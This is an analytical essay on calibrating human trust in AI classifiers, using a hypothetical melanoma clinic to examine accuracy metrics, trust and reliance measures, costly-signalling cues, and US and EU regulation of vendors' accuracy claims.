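Trust in a classifier is well calibrated when it matches what the classifier can do. Lee and See add two qualities of appropriate trust, resolution and specificity, which matter when capability varies. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a doctor tries five classifiers whose accuracy at her clinic ranges from 60% to 95%, but the accuracy she expects of them ranges only from 76% to 80%. Even if her expectations are about right on average, her resolution is poor because her trust changes little across large differences in capability.

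Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular part of a system or a particular moment. A doctor's trust has high functional specificity if she trusts the classifier more for lesions on the back, where it performs better, than for lesions on the sole of the foot. Her trust has high temporal specificity if it falls during a week when the camera lens is scratched and recovers once someone replaces it.

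People who readily trust machines may still judge well when to trust them. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of automation complacency noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers noticed 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. A single surprising result can't establish this, but it is a reason not to treat high trust as evidence of overtrust.

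### A belief that matches the metric

At the clinic, the aim that trust should match performance runs into a problem:

1. The doctors see a metric, and they do not see the classifier's performance.
2. Their belief about its accuracy follows the metric.
3. The metric differs from the performance.
4. Their belief can therefore match the metric exactly and still be wrong.

The second premise is only partly true, since Yin and colleagues found that stated accuracy explained a small share of the differences between people. The third is true of only some metrics. Epic reported much higher figures for its first sepsis model than Michigan found, but outside tests of the second model agreed with Epic's figures. The argument therefore shows that a careful reader of a metric can be wrong, by an amount that depends on the metric.

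Simple arithmetic separates the reader's contribution from the metric's:

$$\text{belief}-\text{performance}=(\text{belief}-\text{metric})+(\text{metric}-\text{performance})$$

Suppose the brochure's figure is 90%, but the classifier achieves 78% at the clinic. Dr Ames believes the brochure. Dr Boyd habitually subtracts 12 points from any vendor's printed figure.

| | Belief | Belief − metric | Metric − performance | Error |
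|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Ames | 90% | 0 | +12 | +12 |
| Dr Boyd | 78% | −12 | +12 | 0 |

Dr Ames reads the metric correctly but overestimates the classifier by 12 points because the metric overstates its performance. Dr Boyd reads the metric as 12 points lower than it is, which cancels the metric's error and makes her belief about the classifier exactly right.

Dr Boyd's belief was correct by luck. If the vendor repeated the test on patients like the clinic's and printed the result, 78%, Dr Ames would correctly expect 78%, but Dr Boyd would expect 66%. If the classifier achieved only 60% at the clinic and the brochure stayed the same, Dr Boyd would still expect 78%. Her correct belief is not warranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because the classifier's performance did not cause it. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a study of questionnaires, instead describes warranted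 trust as trust calibrated with trustworthiness, and Dr Boyd's belief would be warranted under that description.

Her discount was correct only by luck, but a doctor who had followed up 20 medical products and found that their accuracy usually fell by about 12 points in local use would have good evidence for the same discount. Two people can therefore hold the same correct belief with very different justification, and a researcher who records only the belief can't distinguish them.

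If a clinic trained both doctors to believe the brochure, Dr Ames's error would stay the same and Dr Boyd's would rise from 0 to 12 points. Teaching people to read a metric will reliably improve their beliefs only if the metric is close to the model's actual performance.

### What researchers compare trust with

Researchers who study calibration need a figure for performance too, and they often use a metric. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying trust while people use an AI system, calculates

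$$\Delta_t=H_t-M_t$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of the person's trust at time $t$ and $M_t$ is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. If the gap is larger than a chosen threshold in either direction, the testbed classes the person as over-trusting or under-trusting and displays a warning.

If the clinic installed a similar tool, entered the brochure's 90% as $M_t$ and set the threshold at 5 points, the tool would class Dr Ames as well calibrated, although her belief is 12 points too high. It would also class Dr Boyd as under-trusting and warn her, although she is the only one with the right belief. The tool measures belief minus metric, so it leaves out the error in the metric itself.

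A score from a held-out test can have the same weakness. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports about 79% accuracy on held-out cases for a model that predicts whether two people who met at a speed-dating event will go on a second date. Its training data had equal numbers of couples who did and did not go on a second date, but only 1,040 of the 5,862 couples in the full data (18%) did. If the test set had the same even balance, the 79% may not hold for couples in general, among whom always predicting "no second date" would be right 82% of the time. Ahn and colleagues do not judge anyone's trust against the 79%, but a researcher who did would be comparing trust with another metric.

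Experimenters can answer this objection by asking only how accurate the classifier was on the cases participants saw. If every participant sees the same 15 photographs and the experimenter has a diagnosis for each, she can count how many the classifier got right. That count has no sampling error. She still has to assume that the diagnoses are correct, but she doesn't have to assume that the photographs represent a larger group of patients.

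The exact figure covers only the test cases, so it can differ from the classifier's accuracy on similar cases, just as benchmark accuracy can differ from generalized accuracy. If the 15 test cases were a random sample and the classifier got 12 right, the estimate of its accuracy on similar cases would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether participants' trust should match accuracy on the test cases or on similar cases.

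### An experiment with skin lesions

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used fixed cases of this kind to study explainable AI, systems that show users something about how they reached an answer. They asked 418 people in the UK, most with no special knowledge of skin cancer, to judge a classifier's predictions for 15 lesions. For each lesion, participants saw a score for how likely it was to be melanoma, a score for how far the model could rely on its training for that image, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy estimates earned a £1.50 bonus.

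Ventura and colleagues randomly varied participants' introduction to the system, or onboarding, and which of five packages of 15 lesions they judged. One onboarding group saw no examples of predictions, and others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Six cases in each package had a particular pattern, such as a confident wrong prediction. The researchers drew the other nine at random while making sure that each package included every kind of right and wrong answer.

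They compared participants' ratings with six indicators of performance. These included the system's overall accuracy, which participants had learned about during onboarding, and its accuracy, precision and recall on the lesions each participant saw. They measured calibration as the distance between a rating and an indicator. The table shows how much of the variation between participants is explained by the lesions and by the onboarding, first for the ratings and then for the distances, averaged over the six indicators.

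| | Ratings: lesions | Ratings: onboarding | Distances: lesions | Distances: onboarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the task | 6.4% | 5.4% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% | 33.1% | 3.1% |
| Trust questionnaire afterwards | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.5% |

The lesions explained about ten times as much of the variation in calibration as the onboarding did. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in prediction quality, and that experience with a system matters more than advance information.

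However, the distances are weak evidence for that inference. Suppose every participant rated every prediction 70 without noticing its quality. Those whose package was 70% accurate would have a distance of 0, and those whose package was 90% accurate would have a distance of 20. The package would explain all the variation in distance without having influenced any rating. The ratings are better evidence of what people noticed, and the lesions and the onboarding had similar, small effects on them.

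Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did. Their statistical models of calibration over time did not produce reliable estimates, so the experiment doesn't rule out an improvement. Participants also had little chance to learn, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, people saw the model's score and adjusted to it. Judging 15 cases without feedback is closer to a clinic's first weeks with a classifier, before the biopsy results come back.

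Surprisingly, people who were warned about rotated and blurred photographs rated their trust about 6 points higher than those who saw no examples. This was the only clear difference in trust ratings between the onboarding groups. Participants may have taken the openness as a good sign, but this group also received the most information, so the experiment can't show that the warning itself raised their trust.

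Average trust during the task was 70 out of 100. In every onboarding group, it was statistically indistinguishable from the system's accuracy on the lesions participants had seen. Ventura and colleagues warn that this match may be a coincidence rather than evidence of good calibration. People who start with a moderately favourable view of medical AI would look well calibrated whenever an experimenter happened to choose cases on which the system did moderately well.

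Ratings on the three sliders were strongly correlated, at 0.93 for trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 for trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, and 0.87 for trust and estimated accuracy. Researchers distinguish these ideas carefully, but the participants may not have, even though they were fluent in English and most had degrees. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of 43 conference papers, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that scholars themselves use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of a system and for a person's perception of it. Participants can report only their perception on a slider. The three sliders also appeared together for every case, which may have encouraged participants to move them to similar positions.

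### Questionnaires, advice and decisions

Asking people how much they trust a system is the simplest way to measure trust, and a questionnaire can cover attitudes that never show in behaviour. But most tools for measuring trust depend on context, as *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) points out, and a questionnaire score has no natural unit. Ventura and colleagues used a 30-item scale with answers from 1 to 5 and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Someone who chose 4 for every item would score 0.75. Subtracting the classifier's accuracy of 0.78 gives −0.03, which looks like nearly perfect calibration, but agreeing with 30 statements doesn't mean that she expects 75 right answers in 100. Asking her how many of the next 100 answers will be right avoids this problem, although it measures only one part of trust.

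Another approach is to observe how far someone moves towards a model's advice. Ahn and colleagues asked 1,511 people, in two experiments, to estimate the chance that each of a series of couples would go on a second date. Participants then saw the model's estimate and could revise their own. The weight of advice is

$$\text{WoA}=\frac{\text{initial estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{initial estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

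If a participant first estimates 40%, sees the model's estimate of 80% and revises hers to 70%, her weight of advice is (40 − 70)/(40 − 80), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. A weight above 1 means she moved past the model's estimate, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. The formula is unstable when the initial estimate is close to the model's, so Ahn and colleagues excluded cases where the two were less than 15 points apart.

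Some participants learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date. This feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. It reduced the errors in people's final estimates by only about 0.16 and 0.05, and the second reduction was not statistically significant. Feedback also made people's revisions more erratic. The share of estimates that moved past the model's rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. After following the model had made their answer worse, people tended to give less weight to its next estimate.

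The weight of advice measures how much advice influences a person, not whether that influence was deserved. Ahn and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. A common alternative counts every acceptance of a wrong answer as overtrust. But a model that is 90% accurate still fails in 10% of cases, and Ahn and colleagues point out that it's hard to predict which. Under the alternative measure, a person who sensibly followed such a model every time would be counted as overtrusting it in 10% of cases.

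*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, which is essentially the switch fraction from the speed-dating experiments. It then compares the person's results with how well an ideal decision-maker could have done with the information available.

Suppose Dr Ames and the classifier diagnose the same 100 lesions. They agree on 70 and are both right about 60 of those. They disagree on the other 30.

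| | Disagreements | Classifier right | Dr Ames right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photographs | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Blurred photographs | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The classifier is right about 78 lesions in total, and Dr Ames is right about 72. Her final score depends on how often and when she follows it.

| What Dr Ames does when they disagree | Reliance | Right answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the classifier | 100% | 78 |
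| Follows it only on sharp photographs | 67% | 84 |
| Follows it two times in three, at random | 67% | 76 |
| Follows it every other time, at random | 50% | 75 |

The ideal decision-maker gets 84 right, so the appropriate level of reliance is 67%. The baseline is 78, the better of the doctor's and the classifier's scores alone. Combining the two can therefore add at most 6 right answers.

Suppose Dr Ames follows the classifier in every other disagreement, 15 in all, and gets 75 right. The framework divides her shortfall of 9 from 84 into two parts. If she had followed it in the best 15 disagreements, all on sharp photographs, she would have got 81 right. The drop from 84 to 81 is her reliance loss, which comes from following the classifier too rarely. The drop from 81 to 75 is her discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. As shares of the 6 available points, these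 losses are 50% and 100%.

If she followed it at random two times in three, her reliance loss would be zero, and a measure of how often she relied on it would show no problem. But she would get 76 right, two fewer than if she had followed it every time.

The framework separates problems that a single count of correct and incorrect reliance mixes together, but it requires a more demanding experiment. Participants have to give their own answer before they see the AI's, and the researcher needs the correct answers and a good estimate of how often the participant and the AI are each right in each kind of case. Those estimates come from a finite set of cases, so the ideal score is uncertain. Many studies use simpler measures. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example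 by how often people follow a system's predictions, although trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour.

### Trust in one answer

A doctor who knows only a classifier's average accuracy can't tell which answers to trust, because she has the same reason to trust all of them. Across the 100 lesions, the classifier correctly classifies 54 of the 60 sharp photographs (90%) and 24 of the 40 blurred ones (60%), for an average of 78%. If she expects 78% accuracy on every photograph, she will underestimate the classifier by 12 points on the sharp ones and overestimate it by 18 points on the blurred ones. These errors cancel when averaged over all 100 lesions, so her trust looks perfectly calibrated.

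Researchers therefore use separate measures for calibration and for the ability to distinguish good answers from bad. The expected calibration error groups answers by how confident a person is in them and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average confidence}_m-\text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the metric from the sepsis studies, often shortened to AUC. In this setting, it is the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

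| Confidence in sharp photographs | Confidence in blurred photographs | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 78% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.71 |

A doctor who holds the beliefs in the last row overestimates the classifier's accuracy everywhere, but she still knows which answers to check. Her beliefs are more useful than the calibrated 78% for deciding where to spend her time.

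*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures to study how well people judge individual answers from language models. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

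People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Given the models' ordinary explanations, they were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal confidence distinguished them better (AUC 0.75 to 0.78), so the explanations left out useful information the models had produced. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at judging answers in it.

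The choice of questions may partly explain the overestimates. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants used to easier questions could have had accurate expectations for everyday use and still overestimated the models in the experiment. That would not explain the low AUC, because mixing easy and hard questions should make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so both gaps may be larger or smaller for current models.

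In further experiments that varied the explanations, people were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at telling whether it was right. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Length was therefore a misleading cue, while statements of certainty were more useful because people's confidence rose and fell with them. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. They simulated this with existing responses and did not test a system that chose its wording this way.

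Better judgments of the models did not lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could learn that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to choose a better one. Dr Ames does better with the blurred photographs, where she is right in 8 of her 10 disagreements with the classifier.

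## When a metric is a warranted cue

Liao and Sundar set three conditions for a warranted cue:

1. Truthfulness: the system's creator uses the cue truthfully, without intending to deceive.
2. Relevance: the cue reflects the model's ability, the intentions behind it or the integrity of its process.
3. Calibration: the cue leads its target users to trust that attribute about as much as they should.

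The third condition depends on the users, so a cue can be warranted for one audience but not for another. A table of recall and false alarm rates might lead a hospital statistician to a sound judgment but mean nothing to a patient.

### The clinic's 90%

The vendor's engineers measured the 90% honestly, so the brochure meets the truthfulness condition unless the vendor printed the figure to mislead. Suppose the vendor had printed its precision, 94%, because it knew that most doctors would mistake this for the share of melanomas found. The figure would be true, but the vendor would fail the condition because it meant to deceive. A doctor can't easily tell these cases apart, since she doesn't know why the vendor chose its figure.

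The 90% figure easily meets the relevance condition. Liao and Sundar accept any cue that gives supporting evidence about the model, including evidence from outside its development, such as users' reviews and audit records. The app's attractive design doesn't qualify. But the condition only separates relevant cues from irrelevant ones, and the doctors need to know how relevant the figure is. A test in which half the lesions were melanomas gives some evidence about how the model would perform in a clinic where 1 in 20 lesions is a melanoma, but a test on the clinic's own patients would give much more.

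The 90% accuracy figure does worst on calibration. Liao and Sundar would test a cue the way Jacovi and colleagues test trust, by changing the model's quality and checking whether people's trust changes consistently with it. The result depends on which measure of quality the researcher uses. The weaker version of the classifier finds only 60 of the 100 melanomas in the vendor's test. Its accuracy there is 77.5%, 12.5 points below the original's. At the clinic, where most lesions are harmless, its accuracy would be 93.25% instead of 94.5%, but it would miss 40 melanomas a year instead of 15. A doctor who lowered her trust by 12.5 points would be overreacting to the change in accuracy at the clinic, and perhaps underreacting to the change in missed cancers.

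Such tests are expensive, so Liao and Sundar also offer a shortcut. They expect a cue to be more likely to calibrate trust if its users are able and motivated to examine it carefully, or if it doesn't trigger an unfounded rule of thumb. The first condition is too lenient when applied to the brochure. Even a doctor with statistical training and time to study the claim "90% accurate" couldn't work out how often the classifier's alarms would be right at her clinic, because the claim doesn't include the recall, the false alarm rate or the mix of lesions in the test.

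### Expensive cues

Liao and Sundar draw on costly signalling theory, from evolutionary psychology, to guard against deception. Animals and people can often gain by exaggerating their qualities, so according to the theory, evolution favours signals that are too demanding for individuals without those qualities to produce. Liao and Sundar propose that the AI industry should likewise prioritise cues that require a real investment, such as comprehensive documentation, certification by an established review board and a good audit record.

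Expense alone doesn't make a cue reliable, however. Suppose a sale to the clinic is worth £10,000 and an outside test costs £4,000. A good classifier has a 90% chance of passing, and a poor one has a 5% chance. If the clinic buys only a classifier that passes, the good vendor can expect to gain £5,000 by taking the test and the poor vendor can expect to lose £3,500, so only the good vendor has a reason to take it. In general, the test separates them if

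$$p_{\text{poor}}\,B < c < p_{\text{good}}\,B$$

where $c$ is the cost of the test, $B$ is the value of the sale and $p$ is each vendor's chance of passing. Now suppose both vendors could win the sale by spending the same £4,000 on a beautiful app. Each would gain £6,000, and the doctors would learn nothing about the classifiers. Liao and Sundar define expense as any investment a creator must make to present a cue believably, and this definition omits the part of the theory that matters most, which is that the signal must be harder to afford for those who lack the quality.

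Accuracy figures don't fit well into their proposal. In the diagnosis app example, Liao and Sundar rate performance metrics as a low-expense cue, because the app's makers only need to plug in results from the model's development. The vendor of a useless classifier can print "90%" as cheaply as an honest vendor can. A good test may cost far more than the printing, since the engineers need many photographs with confirmed diagnoses, but the doctors can't tell from the number whether anyone paid for one. They would need another cue, such as an auditor's report, before they had much reason to believe the number.

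Liao and Sundar concede that costly practices could marginalise smaller businesses, and they want a more nuanced account of expense before it informs policy. If a hospital study costs £200,000, a vendor with 500 client clinics pays £400 per clinic, while a vendor with five pays £40,000 per clinic. The smaller vendor might have the better classifier but be unable to afford the study that would show it. A public body could reduce this disadvantage by testing every vendor's product on the same cases, though someone would still have to pay for the tests.

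### Better ways to report performance

The vendor or the clinic could improve on a bare "90%" in several ways.

| Change | What the doctors might read |
|---|---|
| Error bars | 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 94% |
| Results by subgroup | 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin |
| Named target population | 85% of melanomas found and 5% of harmless moles flagged, among patients at a specialist hospital |
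| Outside evaluation | A university with no stake in the product measured 87% |
| Trial on the clinic's own cases | 21 of 25 melanomas found |

A trial on the buyer's own cases has the most direct support from experiments with users. In the speed-dating experiments, people followed a model more after they had seen it do well, and this observed accuracy affected them more than the stated figure did. A local trial is also highly relevant, and it makes deception harder because the vendor doesn't choose the cases. Its main weakness is its small size. In three months, the clinic would see about 500 patients, 25 of them with melanoma. If the classifier found 21 of those, its recall would be 84%, with a confidence interval from about 70% to 98%. The doctors would also need true diagnoses for the lesions it cleared. They may also react too strongly to the results, as participants in the experiments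 did after 20 cases.

Behzad and colleagues told participants how accurate a model was for people similar to the one in each question, which is close to reporting results by subgroup. These participants made better decisions than people without the model, but they also followed more of its high-confidence mistakes. For the clinic, separate figures for the two groups of patients would be more relevant than an average that fits neither.

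Performance figures for subgroups need a large test set. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses the difficulty of representing several characteristics at once in a test for melanoma detection. Two sexes, four skin types, four age bands and two diagnoses make 64 combinations, so 200 photographs would leave about three for each. Developers often settle for getting the proportions right for each characteristic separately. Half the people in such a test could be women and half could have dark skin, with no women with dark skin among them. The vendor could then report impressive figures for women and for dark skin, but nobody would know how well the classifier worked for women with dark skin.

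The evidence for error bars is less direct. The experiments on stated accuracy gave people a single percentage, so they can't show whether an interval would have improved judgment. Liao and Sundar warn that patients may have difficulty with quantitative uncertainty, and cite work by Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman on how displays of uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects. An interval can also make an irrelevant figure look more scientific, because a large test on the wrong kind of patient produces a narrow interval. A vendor could find out whether error bars help by giving some doctors the single figure and others the interval, then asking all of them how many of their next 100 lesions the classifier will get right.

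A vendor can name the population in one more line of the brochure, which makes the claim easier to check. A doctor who knew how could compare the specialist hospital's patients with her own and adjust for her clinic's prevalence. A better brochure would give her the adjusted figure and state that, at a clinic where 1 lesion in 20 is a melanoma, about 47 of every 100 flagged patients will have cancer. Yin and colleagues described the test data to all their participants simply as large, so their experiments don't show what a more specific description would do. Lai and Tan found that explaining "50%" as 5 right answers out of 10 changed how people used it. Wording can therefore affect reliance, but their result doesn't establish that naming a population would improve it.

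Liao and Sundar support outside evaluation on theoretical grounds but did not test it on users. The researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed generally trusted independent evaluators more than vendors. This suggests that an outside result would be persuasive, but it doesn't show that their trust would match a model's performance. An outside evaluator can catch an inflated claim, as the University of Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model showed. But the result describes the evaluator's own patients, and Epic's second model raised far more false alarms at some health systems than at others. A clinic should therefore prefer an outside test on patients like its own, or use the outside test to decide whether to run a local trial.

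### NIST's draft guidance

NIST's draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026, offers voluntary guidance for organisations that run automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agents. It explains how to define an evaluation's aims, select benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff but hopes it will also help people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every aim, and considers them particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money.

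A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what the clinic needs. It proposes a four-stage method for designing an assessment (test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV) around an organisation's own objectives. The framework covers ordinary machine learning models as well as language models, so the doctors could use it for a lesion classifier. In NIST's terms, they would choose "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts they want to measure. For example, if their main objective was to miss fewer cancers, one event might be a trial on last year's photographs, in which they would judge the classifier by its recall.

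NIST invited comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and on the TEVV-Athlon until 6 October 2026. Such guidance could make a vendor's figures more relevant, but because it is voluntary, it can't stop a vendor from inventing them.

### American cases on accuracy claims

A false accuracy claim costs little to print, but regulators can deter it with a large enough penalty, even if they rarely catch anyone. For example, a vendor that gains £10,000 from a lie, and knows that regulators catch 1 such lie in 100, will profit on average unless the penalty is at least £1 million.

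In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the tool's model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text. In testing, the tool was about 53% accurate on non-academic text generated by AI.

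An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That may be too harsh, because the two FTC documents describe the 53% differently. The announcement calls it the accuracy on general-purpose content, which could include human writing. The analysis mentions only AI-generated text, and if the test contained nothing else, the 53% was the tool's recall. A coin toss would flag half of the AI text and half of the human text. If the tool flagged 53% of AI text and only 2% of human text, it would be 75.5% accurate on an even mix, though it would still miss nearly half the AI text and fall far short of 98% accuracy.

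Workado settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the FTC's final order to 28 August 2025. The order allows Workado to claim that a detection product is effective only if the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it at the time. According to the analysis of the proposed order, the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and Workado must describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. This disclosure resembles naming the population, because customers could read what kind of text Workado had tested.

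None of the proposed order's nine provisions required Workado to pay a fine, although each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. It is also unclear how much testing would have been enough. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the standards for evidence about AI performance as still developing and likely to require information about a model's testing and training.

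Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) reports that the state's investigation found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully.

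Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it denies any wrongdoing, believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately, and considers the state's press release a misrepresentation of the agreement. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the figure was false. But supporting the claim would take an unusually large test. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would have to check about 300,000 outputs to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Readers would also need to know what counts as severe, and whether the rate is per summary, per sentence or per word.

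### European duties to declare accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's page, requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions of use, whether or not any advertisement is misleading. Article 13 adds a general duty of transparency. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the instructions should make deployers, the organisations that use a system, aware of its risks and limitations. The clinic would be a deployer and the vendor a provider.

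The Act uses "accuracy" more broadly than statisticians do. In its request for technical standards, the European Commission defined it as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A provider therefore can't assume that the share of correct answers is the right metric. It has to list its metrics in its technical documentation, justify them for the particular system, and give accuracy levels both overall and for relevant groups of people.

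The Act doesn't specify how high the accuracy has to be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no single threshold could work because the right one depends on what the system is used for. If a melanoma detector replaces examinations by a dermatologist, they think it should do better than dermatologists. If it only helps general practitioners decide which patients to refer, a lower level may be enough. A European standard on accuracy and robustness was still in draft when they wrote, and they expect it to explain how to choose and validate metrics but leave most value judgments to providers and regulators. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) lists open questions about Articles 13 and 15 and identifies the Act's broad scope as a central challenge.

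The clinic will have to wait for these duties to apply. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for medical devices and other products already covered by EU safety law, which would probably include a melanoma detector. Systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring have until 2 December 2027. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, writing before the delay, expected regulators to be able to impose fines of up to €15 million from August 2027.

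### True figures from unsuitable tests

A vendor can obey a rule against false figures and still mislead its customers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin cancer app that claimed 99.8% accuracy. If 2 people in 1,000 had melanoma, a program that told everyone they were healthy would also be right 99.8% of the time. The news headline they cite describes the app's accuracy as being "in ruling out cancer", which may mean the share of all-clears that are correct, but that program would score 99.8% on this measure too. The app may be much better than the program, but a reader can't tell from the figure, even if it is true.

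Workado's case shows how a regulator could challenge an accuracy figure that is true but comes from the wrong test. Suppose the company had measured 98% accuracy on academic essays, and one in ten of its customers' texts was academic. With 53% accuracy on the rest, the tool would be right about 57.5% of the time. A rule that only forbade invented numbers would still allow Workado to advertise the 98%. The FTC's complaint went further, alleging that the model could not reach 98% "for its intended purpose" of classifying the marketing text that customers submitted. The order prohibits misleading claims as well as unsupported ones, but it binds only Workado.

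The AI Act offers another possible way to challenge the vendor's brochure figure. Article 15's duty to declare accuracy would not be enough, since the vendor could meet it by truthfully declaring 90% and naming the metric. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that Article 10 also addresses whether test data suit a system's intended purpose. A vendor that sells a classifier for ordinary clinics would struggle to defend a test in which half the lesions were melanomas, at least if accuracy was the only metric it reported. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without "misunderstandings or misleading statements", but a recital alone doesn't create a duty.

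These European rules still leave gaps. The vendor justifies its metrics in its technical documentation, but doctors receive the instructions for use instead. "Ordinary clinics" can also describe places with very different cameras and patients, so a test that suits the intended purpose in general may not suit this clinic.

Rules about data and metrics also can't guarantee that a doctor will understand the result. The Texas settlement comes closest to Liao and Sundar's calibration condition, because Pieces agreed to ensure that hospital staff understand how much they should rely on its products. To check that, someone would have to ask the staff what they expect the software to get right, then compare their answers with how often it gets those things right.
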